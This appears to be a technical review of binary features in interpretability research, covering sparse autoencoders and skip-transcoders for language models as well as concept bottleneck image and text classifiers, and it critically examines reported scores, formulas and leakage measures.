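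The unweighted scores can overstate how well an explanation fits a feature. Quirke and colleagues examined a feature with perfect scores, whose explanation was the verb "search" and its variants. The feature stayed off at several other occurrences of such words in the same texts. The judge received no such counterexamples because the texts without the feature were chosen at random, and few of them were about searching.

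On SmolLM2-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, binary skip-transcoders came out ahead by either way of averaging:

| Score ($F_1$) | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

This result comes from a single training run, averaged over four layers. The two continuous detection scores are identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Quirke and colleagues used Signum for all dictionaries on the larger model, so the run differs from the main experiments in optimiser as well as model. The run could also have missed the most frequent features in its sample. Even so, the result contradicts the paper's main conclusion on the only larger model the paper covers.

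### Sparse probing

A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only a few of a dictionary's features to recognise a concept. Quirke and colleagues ran this test on SmolLM2-135M with $k=32$, and repeated it after fine-tuning the skip-transcoders so that the language model's predictions changed as little as possible. Higher scores are better, and the margins are standard errors over three runs:

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, Gumbel | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
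|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 ± 1.7 | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 69.5 ± 1.0 | 69.1 ± 2.1 | 64.0 ± 0.5 |
| 9 | 60.3 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 3.5 | 67.6 ± 0.2 | 60.4 ± 0.7 | 67.8 ± 1.5 |
| 18 | 64.7 ± 2.1 | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 0.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 0.8 | 76.8 ± 0.2 | 74.5 ± 0.5 | 77.3 ± 0.4 |

The paper's scores don't match its statement that binary dictionaries did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. Binary features were ahead in three of the four layers before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed no score by more than 1.7 points. In layer 0, the plain binary version was behind both before and after fine-tuning.

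The plain binary and continuous versions differ by at most about two standard errors in every layer, so no single layer shows which is better. The evidence for the Gumbel version is stronger, since it matched the continuous one in layer 0 and beat it in the other three, by 7.3 points in layer 9. This agrees with the results of Gallifant and colleagues, whose text classifiers performed almost as well without feature strengths.

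### An autoencoder that penalises entropy

TopK limits how many features are active on each token but places no limit on how often any one of them fires. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, penalise the features' statistics over a whole batch of inputs instead. For a vector $h$ of activations, their autoencoder computes

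$$z = H_0(W_{\text{in}}\,h), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\,z + b .$$

The autoencoder doesn't use TopK, so any number of features can be active. Its encoder has no bias, so the code depends only on the direction of $h$, and $h$ and $2h$ always get the same bits. As defined, the encoder therefore can't separate properties that share a direction but differ in distance from the origin, although Cho and colleagues suggest that binary features can. The encoder can still make a feature rare without a bias, because activations in language models tend to share a large common component, and a weight vector that points away from it has the same effect as a negative bias.

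The training loss has three parts:

$$L = \frac1n\sum_h \|h-\hat h\| \;+\; \alpha_e\sum_i \mathcal{H}(p_i) \;+\; \alpha_c\sum_{i\ne j}\big|\mathrm{cov}(z_i,z_j)\big| .$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the batch on which feature $i$ is active, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of a bit with that frequency, the average number of bits of information that one observation of it provides:

$$\mathcal{H}(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

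The last part of the loss penalizes features that rise and fall together. Binary features make both penalties easy to compute, because the entropy of a bit depends only on how often it is 1, while the entropy of thousands of real numbers is extremely hard to estimate.

Even in the version of February 2026, the paper prints the entropy without its second term. The omission would matter for frequent features:

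| Firing frequency | Entropy as printed | Correct entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 0.066 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.081 |

The printed function peaks at a frequency of 37%, rather than the correct 50%, so as a penalty it would push a feature that fires on 40% of inputs towards being always on. The same version gives the correct substitute gradient, $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$.

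Cho and colleagues tested the entropy estimate on artificial data. They generated vectors of 2,048 numbers by adding up a random subset of $r$ perpendicular directions, each included with probability one half, so the entropy is exactly $r$ bits. For values of $r$ up to 512, the autoencoder's estimate was close to $r$, and it was clearly higher without the two penalties. This suggests that the term is missing from the printed formula only because of a misprint, since that formula would give $r/2$ for $r$ independent features that are each active half the time. The test is favourable because the data match the autoencoder's assumption of independent binary features.

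On real activations, the sum of the separate entropies is generally only an upper bound on the entropy of the code. Two bits with zero covariance are independent, but three bits can be pairwise independent even when any two determine the third. Cho and colleagues use the estimate to track information through Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, without anyone having to explain the binary features. The estimate rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off, which takes more tokens in deeper layers.

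### Counting interpretable features

To explain features, Cho and colleagues first need to rank them by strength, which binary features don't have. They replace the bit with a measure of how unusual it is,

$$\beta = \log_2 |z-p| ,$$

and call this burstiness. A feature that fires on 0.1% of inputs gets a burstiness of almost 0 when it is on and about −10 when it is off. A feature that fires on half of them gets −1 in both cases. If a feature fires on 99.9% of inputs, it gets its highest value when it is off, so an explanation may describe where it is missing.

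A feature counts as active on a token if its burstiness is among the ten highest. A language model looks at five such tokens in context and explains what they have in common. It then judges whether up to eight more tokens fit that explanation, and the feature's score is the share that do. The feature is active on all of these tokens, so an explanation that is far too broad can still score well. The $F_1$ used by Quirke and colleagues would penalise false positives.

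A feature counts as interpretable if its score is above zero, for which a single fitting token is enough. Every dictionary had four times as many features as the layer has activations. The numbers below are interpretable features, with the mean score of all active features in brackets and GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Llama 3.2 model, layer | Binary | TopK | Fixed cut at 0.5 | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
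| 1B, 5 | 2,449 (0.439) | 2,763 (0.445) | 6 (0.294) | 1,251 (0.294) |
| 1B, 9 | 3,624 (0.394) | 2,542 (0.461) | 80 (0.596) | 1,274 (0.254) |
| 1B, 11 | 4,140 (0.382) | 2,684 (0.452) | 1,026 (0.557) | 1,380 (0.260) |
| 1B, 14 | 3,971 (0.323) | 2,004 (0.418) | 2,250 (0.435) | 1,600 (0.217) |
| 3B, 20 | 6,805 (0.348) | 2,508 (0.425) | 3,580 (0.437) | 1,289 (0.312) |

The binary autoencoder found the largest number of interpretable features in four of the five cases, while TopK found more in layer 5. Its mean score was lower than TopK's in all five. Cho and colleagues argue that it also picks up features that are hard to put into words. One of these fires on tokens that end in "em", as in "trembled". The judge explained this feature as trembling and shaking, and the feature scored zero.

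They also show that the binary autoencoder has the highest mean score once they drop its worst features, but they don't drop the worst features of the other dictionaries. In layer 11, the binary dictionary's best 3,500 features average 0.574. Removing the features that score zero from the TopK dictionary leaves 2,684, which average 0.575. The binary dictionary thus has about 800 more features at the same average quality, a real but smaller advantage. In layer 14, the binary dictionary's best 3,970 features average 0.496, compared with 0.564 for the 2,004 that remain in the TopK dictionary.

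Cho and colleagues see no significant difference in reconstruction error, but the binary autoencoder's error was about 25% to 100% higher than TopK's in every row. In layer 14, the ReLU autoencoder's error was more than a thousand times lower, probably because its weak penalty let it use many features at once. A compression experiment in the same paper gives a clearer idea of the loss. It stores only the bits that differ from each feature's more common value, which is enough to recover the full code. The average cosine similarity between the original and decoded activations was 0.68 in layer 5 and 0.80 in layer 11. Even at the best possible length, a decoded vector with a similarity of 0.80 misses 36% of the original's squared length. Cho and colleagues attribute the low similarities to errors in length, but cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. They don't report how the language model's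 predictions change when it runs on the decoded activations.

### Why the two papers disagree about dense features

Quirke and colleagues conclude that binarising creates dense features, which fire on almost every input, while Cho and colleagues conclude that their binary autoencoder removes them. The entropy penalty cannot fully explain this removal, because it discourages unnecessary information from frequent and rare features alike. An entropy of 700 bits could come from 8,192 features that each fire on about 1% of inputs, or from 700 features that each fire on half of them. In the artificial test, the correct solution consists entirely of features that fire half the time.

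Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. A feature that fires half the time has a burstiness of −1, lower than that of any feature in its less common state. It can reach the top ten only on inputs where fewer than ten other features are in their less common state. The rescaling therefore hides any dense features in the dictionary from the evaluation. Cho and colleagues credit the rescaling, along with the penalty, for the sparse activity they see. Their plot of firing frequencies shows no dense binary features, but they don't specify whether it counts raw bits or features top-ranked by burstiness.

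The two papers also start from different continuous dictionaries. Quirke and colleagues compare binary features with continuous TopK features, none of which fire on more than 10% of tokens in the layer they plot, so binarising could add dense features there but not remove any. Cho and colleagues want to remove the dense features found in what they call typical sparse autoencoders, and their ReLU version has a sparsity penalty with a weight of only $10^{-7}$.

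Finally, TopK may itself produce dense features when the values are binary. A continuous dictionary with $k=32$ that needs only 20 features for a token can give the other 12 tiny activations. In a binary dictionary, every positive pre-activation that survives TopK adds its full decoder direction. To activate only 20 of 16,384 features, the encoder has to keep all the other pre-activations at or below zero. It may be easier to learn a few features whose directions do little harm on most tokens and use them to make up the 32. The autoencoder of Cho and colleagues does not select a fixed number of features, so it has no need for such filler.

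### Whether polysemanticity can be eliminated

Quirke and colleagues suggest that the dictionary moves information from the weak activations of continuous features into dense binary features, which fire very often and are hard to explain. If so, some polysemanticity would be impossible to eliminate, because removing it in one place makes it reappear in another. They connect this to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that the mind is holistic and not built from logical atoms, but say they suspect this and can't prove it.

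In one experiment, they sorted the binary features of one layer by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with about equal numbers of firings, and deleted one group at a time. Deleting nearly any group raised the loss by the same amount, except for two groups with very high scores. Activations of low-scoring, hard-to-explain features therefore contribute about as much to the model's predictions as most others. This doesn't show that they contain the information from weak activations, though. Deleting a filler feature that the decoder relies on would also raise the loss, even if the feature conveys almost nothing about the token. A more direct test would check whether dense binary features fire where continuous features are weakly active.

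Several narrower explanations remain possible. One is the optimiser, because binary autoencoders collapsed under Adam, while the larger model, trained with Signum, gave the opposite result on weighted scores. But Cho and colleagues used Adam and kept thousands of features active. In their design, every feature gets a gradient on every input, so a feature that is wrongly off can recover, whereas with TopK a feature outside the top $k$ gets no gradient.

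Unused features could also contribute, since Quirke and colleagues report that some of their dictionaries had many of them. If 90% of a dictionary is dead, the remaining features fire ten times as often on average as they would if all were in use, and each has to represent a wider range of inputs. A wider dictionary with fewer dead features might divide that range among features that are easier to explain. But Quirke and colleagues point out that binary features may need a dictionary too wide to train at reasonable cost, and that an extremely wide one would end up with a separate feature for every input.

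A dense feature may also have a single meaning that the judge can't find. If a quantity varies symmetrically around its average, the best single cut is at the average, and the resulting bit is on half the time. The bit has a clear meaning, "above average", but a language model that reads short texts is unlikely to guess it without knowing the quantity. Cho and colleagues expect binary dictionaries to split continuous properties into several features. In a skip-transcoder, the direct linear path already covers any part of the output that is linear in the input, so only the remaining quantities would need such bits.

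Quirke and colleagues also didn't penalise frequent firing. They mention that a team at Google DeepMind had tried such penalties on sparse autoencoders and didn't find the approach especially promising. Whether the penalties would help with binary features is still an open question.

The results of Cho and colleagues give some support to the idea that uninterpretable material turns up elsewhere. In layer 14, 35% of the active binary features scored zero, compared with 26% of the TopK features. In Cho and colleagues' dictionary, this material would sit in many rarely active features instead of a few dense ones. But some of the zeros are failures of the judge, as with the "em" tokens. The evidence supports the claim that adding a binary step after TopK on a small model produced a few dense features that were hard to explain, which is narrower than the claim about neural activations in general.

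### Between one bit and a real number

Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes. They suggest mixing binary and continuous features, in a proportion that is either fixed or learned during training. For example, a feature for Arabic script could be binary, while a feature for position in the text could be continuous.

Cho and colleagues tried a related design, in which groups of $C$ bits share one decoder direction and together form a number between 0 and 1:

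$$v = \frac{1}{2^C-1}\sum_{j=0}^{C-1} 2^j z_j .$$

With $C=2$ the possible strengths are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Each bit has its own encoder weights, so the levels don't have to correspond to cuts on a single pre-activation. The number of decoder directions stays the same. In layer 11 of the 1B model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the results were:

| Bits per direction | Reconstruction error | Active features | Interpretable features | Mean score |
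|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 3,882 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 2,951 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 2,170 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 2,029 | 0.376 |

The second bit reduces the error by 30%, to slightly below that of the continuous TopK dictionary (0.008). The third and fourth bits together remove only another 10% of the original error. The number of interpretable features falls with every added bit, and with three or more bits it is lower than with TopK (2,540). Cho and colleagues interpret the decline as separate binary features merging back into continuous ones. This design gives every direction the same number of bits, so a feature that needs only one bit still gets four if other features need four.

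## Binary concept indicators in image and text classifiers

The concepts in a concept bottleneck model are usually named before training, whereas a dictionary feature is named afterwards, when somebody looks at what activates it. The bottleneck model scores a photograph for each concept on a list, such as "black wings" or "hooked bill", and computes its answer, such as the species of bird, from these scores alone, usually with a single linear layer. A user can see which concepts led to the answer, and can correct a wrong score to see whether the answer changes. This works only if each score contains no information beyond the concept it is named after, which is the main reason to replace the scores with bits.

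### Leakage

Crows and ravens both have black wings. Suppose a model gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 on photographs of crows and 0.97 on photographs of ravens. A linear layer with a weight of 200 and a bias of −188 turns these scores into log-odds of −6 and 6 for a raven. The model then separates the two species with 99.8% confidence, using a concept they share. Researchers call this leakage. It makes the explanation "raven, because of the black wings" worthless, and it means that correcting a concept score can cause a misclassification. If a user raises the crow's score to 1 because its wings are plainly black, the log-odds rise to 12 and the model calls the crow a raven.

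If the model learns concepts and species together, gradient descent widens any gap between concept scores that helps distinguish the species. A separately trained concept predictor can also leak species information, because its confidence will vary by species. With a threshold at 0.5, two birds of different species that both score above it get a 1, so the concept no longer distinguishes them.

However, hard bits can also leak information when there are many of them. Suppose a predictor is unreliable on attributes that crows and ravens share, and switches each of them on for 60% of ravens and 40% of crows. Guessing the species from one such bit is right 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 bits is right 85% of the time, and over 101 bits 98% of the time. If the bits don't have to match the concepts they are named after, eight bits are enough to give each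 of 200 species its own code.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, describe leakage as hard to measure and review some remedies. One test hides the relevant part of the object and checks whether the concept's score changes. If the score for "black wings" stays high when the wings are covered, it depends on something else. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez give the model a side channel for information that the concepts lack. This reduces the incentive to encode that information in the concept scores but makes the model partly a black box.

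### A presence bit for every concept

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, attach a bit to each concept that decides whether the classifier may use it for a given image. They build on CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts into the same vector space, so that a photograph and a fitting description get similar vectors. Both networks stay frozen. For each image, the method

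1. computes the image's vector $e$ and its similarity $s_m = e\cdot t_m$ to the text vector $t_m$ of each concept $m$;
2. multiplies $e$ by a learned matrix to get a logit $a_m$ and a presence probability $q_m = \sigma(a_m)$ for each concept;
3. obtains a presence indicator $z_m$, which is a binary Concrete sample with temperature 0.1 in training and a random bit with probability $q_m$ at test time;
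4. gives class $c$ the score $\sum_m v_{cm}\, z_m\, s_m$, with learned weights $v_{cm}$.

Nothing so far would stop the model from using every concept. The loss therefore adds to the classification error a penalty for departing from a prior belief that concepts are rare,

$$\beta \sum_m \left[\, q_m \ln\frac{q_m}{\alpha} + (1-q_m)\ln\frac{1-q_m}{1-\alpha} \,\right].$$

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a bit that is on with probability $q_m$ and one that is on with the prior probability $\alpha$. Panousis and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.0001. The bracket is then 0.04 when $q_m$ is 1%, 3.9 when it is 50% and 9.2 when it is 100%. Multiplied by $\beta$, the penalty for 28 concepts that are always on adds only about 0.026 to the loss, so a modest gain in classification outweighs it. A bit that is on half the time adds less than half as much as one that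 is always on, so the penalty also slightly favours uncertain bits.

The paper's formula for the binary Concrete sample uses $\ln q_m$ where the standard formula uses the logit. With this formula, the sample would round to 1 with probability $q_m/(1+q_m)$, so even a concept with a probability of 100% would be off in half of the training samples. The two formulas nearly agree for rare concepts, and the printed one may be a misprint.

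The table below shows results with CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, Places365 contains scenes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of objects. The last column is the reported share of active concepts multiplied by the number available.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all concepts | Accuracy, with presence bits | Concepts available | Active per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
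| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 95.3% | 128 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 80.5% | 824 | 28 |
| CUB | 75.1% | 79.5% | 211 | 28 |
| Places365 | 54.4% | 52.6% | 2,202 | 176 |
| ImageNet | 77.9% | 79.3% | 4,505 | 314 |

The bits raised accuracy on four of the five datasets while switching off at least 86% of the concepts. But few people would read an explanation with 314 concepts. On CUB, other settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gave 82.2% accuracy with 38% of the concepts active and 81.1% with 18%, so halving the number of active concepts lowered accuracy by about one point.

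Restricting the classifier probably improves it because the bits also add information. The matrix that sets them takes the whole image vector as input and is trained through the class labels and the sparsity penalty, so nothing requires the bit for "black wings" to be 1 on images with black wings. A 1 indicates only that the concept is useful for classifying the image, not that it is present. An active concept also passes on its real-valued similarity, so the kind of leakage in the crow example remains possible.

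Random draws at test time make these explanations unrepeatable. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) addresses this by counting a concept as active whenever its probability exceeds 5%. A concept with a probability of 6% therefore always counts as active at test time, although it was inactive in about 94% of the samples drawn during training.

That model has an upper level that compares the whole image with class names and a lower level that divides the image into 16 patches and compares each with finer attributes. The lower level can use only attributes that belong to an active class name. On CUB, this restriction raised the lower level's accuracy from 59.6% to 73.2% and reduced the share of active attributes from 58% to 30%. But the upper level already contains a guess at the species, so the model may be choosing attributes to fit that guess rather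 than using them to identify the species.

CUB lists which of 312 attributes are present in each photograph, so one can check a model's active attributes against that list. The IoU (intersection over union) between the two was 9.5% for the single-level model and 17.6% for the two-level model. Two birds that Panousis and Marcos show have 28 and 30 attributes present. With about 30 present, switching on all 312 would give an IoU of 9.6%, so the single-level model did no better than switching on every attribute. The two-level model's attributes overlapped more with those listed for the species (32.5%) than with those listed for the individual photograph. One would expect this if the model inferred attributes from the species, but a difference in the number of listed attributes could also explain part of it.

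### High accuracy with the wrong concepts

Since accuracy and sparsity both look good in these models, Panousis and Marcos add a measure of whether the active concepts are correct. Their score, Clarity, is the harmonic mean of three shares:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{sparsity}} + \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{accuracy}}} .$$

Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive on an image. Precision is the share of active concepts that the annotations list as present. It counts as 0 for an image with no active concepts. Clarity is the harmonic mean of sparsity, accuracy and precision, so it is low if any of the three is low. With a sparsity of 84%, an accuracy of 83% and a precision of 15%, Clarity is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.61.

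The paper compares three ways to set the presence indicators, all of which compute a logit per concept from the image vector. The first applies a sigmoid and an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the values. The second uses Hard Concrete samples, and the third uses the Bernoulli mechanism of 2023. After training, Panousis and Marcos freeze the indicators, try thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and retrain the linear layer for each so that the classifier can adapt to the threshold. The concept scores come from either CLIP similarities or a predictor trained on the annotated attributes.

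The results on CUB, with the larger of two CLIP encoders and the threshold that gave the highest Clarity, were:

| Concept scores | Presence indicator | Accuracy | Active of 312 | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | None learned | 61.7% | 20 | 65.3% | 0.63 |
| Trained predictor | Sigmoid with L1 | 77.3% | 18 | 47.4% | 0.67 |
| Trained predictor | Hard Concrete | 80.0% | 49 | 33.9% | 0.56 |
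| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| CLIP similarity | Sigmoid with L1 | 68.8% | 8 | 17.5% | 0.37 |
| CLIP similarity | Hard Concrete | 83.2% | 51 | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CLIP similarity | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |

The most accurate model identifies the species correctly 83% of the time, but only 15% of the concepts it selects are correct, compared with roughly 10% if attributes were chosen at random. Even before gating, CLIP's similarities were close to random as detectors of CUB's attributes, with an area under the curve of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A linear layer can still identify species from these similarities because they are several hundred real numbers computed from the image, whether or not they match the attributes they are labelled with.

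The standard model in the first row, which has no learned gate, has the highest precision in the table. Adding the Bernoulli gate raised accuracy by 16 points but lowered precision by 11, even though fewer concepts were active. Part of the extra accuracy therefore probably comes from information the gates carry about the image, as in the earlier model.

On SUN, a collection of scene photographs with 102 attributes, the Bernoulli version again had the highest Clarity (0.51) when the scores came from a trained predictor. With CLIP similarities, the L1 version scored higher (0.32 against 0.28). The source of the concept scores mattered much more than the type of gate. Panousis and Marcos don't recommend one method for every case, since different tuning could change their ranking.

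They also show why the usual measure of concept accuracy, the share of all bits that match the annotations, is misleading. For a photograph with 30 of 312 attributes, a model that marks every attribute as absent scores 90%. The best model in their comparison scored 90.2%.

High Clarity doesn't rule out leakage. In the crow example, "black wings" is correct for both birds, so precision would be 100%. Clarity detects wrong concepts, but not correct concepts whose exact scores contain other information. Panousis and Marcos call low precision a proxy for leakage, but it covers only leakage through wrong concepts. Clarity also ignores recall. The best model has 11 active concepts, of which about 6 are correct, while some 30 are present in the image. That may be enough for an explanation, but not for a description of the bird.

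In a test of the measure on people, 50 participants each saw the active concepts for 30 images, with every concept's contribution to the decision. From these alone, they judged whether the model had classified the image correctly. Their average answer correlated with Clarity at 0.97, with precision at 0.94 and with accuracy at −0.47. Judging by the published p-values, these correlations appear to be based on only eight models, too few to separate 0.97 from 0.94. The study also measures how much participants believed the model rather than how often they were right to.

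### Learning the bits first and naming them later

Park and colleagues remove the real-valued scores. Their Implicit Concept Bottleneck Model is an ordinary image classifier whose last feature layer uses the heavy-tailed activation function in training and the step function at test time. The final linear layer then receives only zeros and ones, which rules out the leakage in the crow example. The model needs neither annotations nor a list of concepts.

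The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of image network, first with binary features and then for the original continuous network. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 94.6% / 94.6% | 80.8% / 80.0% | 74.8% / 74.5% | 72.2% / 72.1% |
| WideResNet | 96.1% / 95.7% | 79.5% / 78.2% | 77.3% / 77.5% | 85.4% / 85.7% |
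| Vision transformer | 96.6% / 96.7% | 89.0% / 88.6% | 88.5% / 87.1% | 86.6% / 86.7% |

The largest loss is 0.3 points and the largest gain is 1.4. These are averages over five runs without error bars, so most of the differences may be noise. Still, binarising this layer clearly did not seriously hurt performance.

Park and colleagues want a concept to be consistent within a class, for example either on or off for nearly all deer. They tested this with WideResNet on CIFAR-10, comparing the binary model with a continuous network whose features they binarised after training. They set a threshold for each of these features to match the overall frequency of ones in the binary model, because a feature could otherwise look consistent just by firing rarely. About half the bits learned in training were on for almost no deer images, and about half were on for almost all of them. The post-hoc bits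 did not cluster this way, so training with the near-step function did more than round the features; it changed what they detected.

It is less clear that this makes them concepts. Park and colleagues require bits that are binary, consistent within each class, and sufficient to predict the class. A network trained to output a random string of zeros and ones for each species could meet all three requirements without any bit corresponding to something visible. A bit that never varies within a class also can't indicate whether a particular bird's wings are hidden. The vision transformer has at least 690 such bits for the 200 species in CUB, though eight are enough to give each species its own code.

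A language model names each bit from class names alone, without seeing any images. It receives one list of classes that switch the bit on and another of classes that leave it off, and has to find the attribute that distinguishes them. For one bit, it answered that the first group consists of woodland birds that forage on the ground and the second of aquatic, marine and aerial specialists. Park and colleagues find that sample images agree well with this description.

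A capable language model could probably also find a plausible difference between two random lists of birds. A stronger test would mix real splits with random ones, or have someone predict from the name alone whether the bit is on for new images. Some of the names also describe the species more than the picture. One of the five most important bits for Bewick's wren supposedly indicates whether a bird extracts its food or snatches it, which a photograph of a perched bird rarely shows.

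The names can be used to explain individual mistakes. Correctly classified wrens have the values 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1 on those five bits, while one misclassified wren has 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. Park and colleagues attribute the error to the bird's apparently stout bill, yellow plumage and open grassland surroundings. The list of changed bits is exact, but the explanation in words is only as accurate as the names.

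### Gates on features that already have names

*InterpretCC*, by Swamy and colleagues, gates inputs that people can already understand, such as the words of a news article or the number of videos a student has watched, so nobody has to name them. One network reads all the inputs and produces a logit for each. The Gumbel-sigmoid, with its temperature fixed at 1, turns each logit into a soft gate, and a second network makes the prediction from the inputs whose gates exceed a threshold.

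At this temperature, many soft gates take intermediate values, so training does little to prepare the second network for hard gates. Swamy and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which a noisy gate with a logit of 0 exceeds in 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of draws, respectively. They report that tuning the threshold and the learning rate was especially important for good results. In some versions, an open gate keeps a real-valued weight, so the mask isn't strictly binary.

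Gating words reduced text classification accuracy modestly. On AG News, a four-topic news dataset, accuracy was 85.7% with gated words and 89.9% with the ungated language model. On film review sentences, classified as positive or negative, it was 88.2% against 91.1%. With three runs each, the confidence intervals overlap. The gates kept about 60% of the words in the short review sentences and a much smaller share in the news articles. A second version, which gates whole groups of words by topic, matched the ungated model on both datasets (90.4% and 91.8%).

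Other data show more variation. In predictions of whether students would pass an online course, the gates kept only about 10% of 45 features, and accuracy rose in two of four courses. In a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements they kept 40%, and accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.2%. The information there seems to be spread over many measurements. (Grouping the measurements by cell nucleus brought accuracy up to 94.9%.)

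According to the paper, its models make it possible to say that an input got its label "because and only because" of certain categories. The second network receives only the selected inputs, but the first network receives all of them and can convey the label through its selection. For example, it could keep "the" in every positive review and "film" in every negative one, and the second network would learn to predict the label from which word was kept. Hard gates, if anything, make this code easier to read. On artificial data with known relevant features, the selections were correct in 94.8% of cases, so the model didn't rely on such a code there. For real reviews, one would have to test whether a classifier trained without the gates can still predict the label from the selected words.

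### Why labels suffer less than reconstructions

Park and colleagues binarised a whole layer and lost at most 0.3 points of accuracy. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features also did well when those features were binarised. However, the binary autoencoder of Cho and colleagues failed to reconstruct a large part of the activations.

The difference partly comes from how errors add up. Suppose an image activates $n$ features, and each adds 0.2 on average to the lead of the correct class over the runner-up. Replacing a feature's strength with a bit changes its contribution by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, then:

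| Features | Average lead | Standard deviation of the total error | Wrong label | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 21% | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.3% | 6.25 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.003% | 25 |

The last column assumes that the features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and that the same errors affect their strengths. The lead grows in proportion to $n$, while the error in the class score grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so rounding has little effect on a classifier with many features. In a reconstruction, errors in different directions can't cancel, so the total squared error grows as fast as the squared size of the vector, and the ratio between them stays the same however many features there are.

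A label also contains much less information than a reconstruction. Identifying one of 200 species takes at most 7.6 bits, and identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes at most 10, whereas a reconstruction has to match hundreds or thousands of real numbers. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct class scores highest, while squared error includes every deviation.

The training set-up also favours classifiers. An image classifier can adjust its layers during training so that binarisation keeps the information needed to predict the label. A sparse autoencoder has to reproduce the activations of a frozen model, and the codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues also did much worse when the language model was frozen. Part of the accuracy lost in binary reconstruction therefore probably comes from the frozen target. None of these experiments trains the same binary features for both classification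 and reconstruction, so they don't show how much each cause contributes.

Next-token prediction is also a classification task, but a more demanding one than classifying birds. Cross-entropy rises when the correct token's lead shrinks, even if the top prediction stays the same. Making an image classifier's features binary could likewise leave all its predicted labels unchanged but make its confidence less reliable, and accuracy alone would not show this.
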